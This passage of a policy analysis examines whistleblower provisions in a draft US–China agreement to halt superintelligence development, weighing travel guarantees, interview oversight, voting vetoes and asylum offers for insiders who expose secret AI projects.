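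Portnoy argued that suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation, but a state that restricts travel for all its leading researchers reveals nothing by refusing to let one family leave. An agreement could instead guarantee regular trips abroad for researchers in sensitive fields and their close relatives, whether or not anyone has reported anything. This would make a whistleblower's departure less conspicuous. China would probably object, because it introduced its travel limits to stop researchers from leaving with what they know.

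Interviews could give insiders another chance to speak, but the papers disagree about the conditions. The catalogue calls for neutral places and guarantees of privacy and safety. The draft agreement and Scher would let the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. A company with trade secrets could reasonably worry about such misconduct, but an official observer would make it almost impossible for the researcher in the example to say anything useful. Most Iraqi scientists would not speak freely even when their government promised to stay out of the room. A neutral observer could protect the trade secrets without reporting back to the researcher's government.

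The drafters could also stop an accused government from voting on inspections of its territory or on the treatment of its whistleblowers. This would fix the draft's worst weakness, but it might keep the United States and China from joining. The drafters gave both countries vetoes because they thought no agreement would work without the two of them.

No government seems to have responded publicly to any of these clauses. They would require China to let its researchers inform the US government, and the United States to protect an engineer who told the Chinese government about a secret American project, which can now bring a life sentence. The negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty declined to adopt even a much less demanding clause.

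The draft agreement acknowledges that the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to halt AI development. It lists measures that governments could take immediately, such as tracking chips and setting up hotlines, but does not include whistleblower protection. That seems a missed opportunity, because the catalogue rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. A government also does not need a treaty to promise asylum to people who expose dangerous secret AI projects and to their parents, although it could not make another state let them leave.
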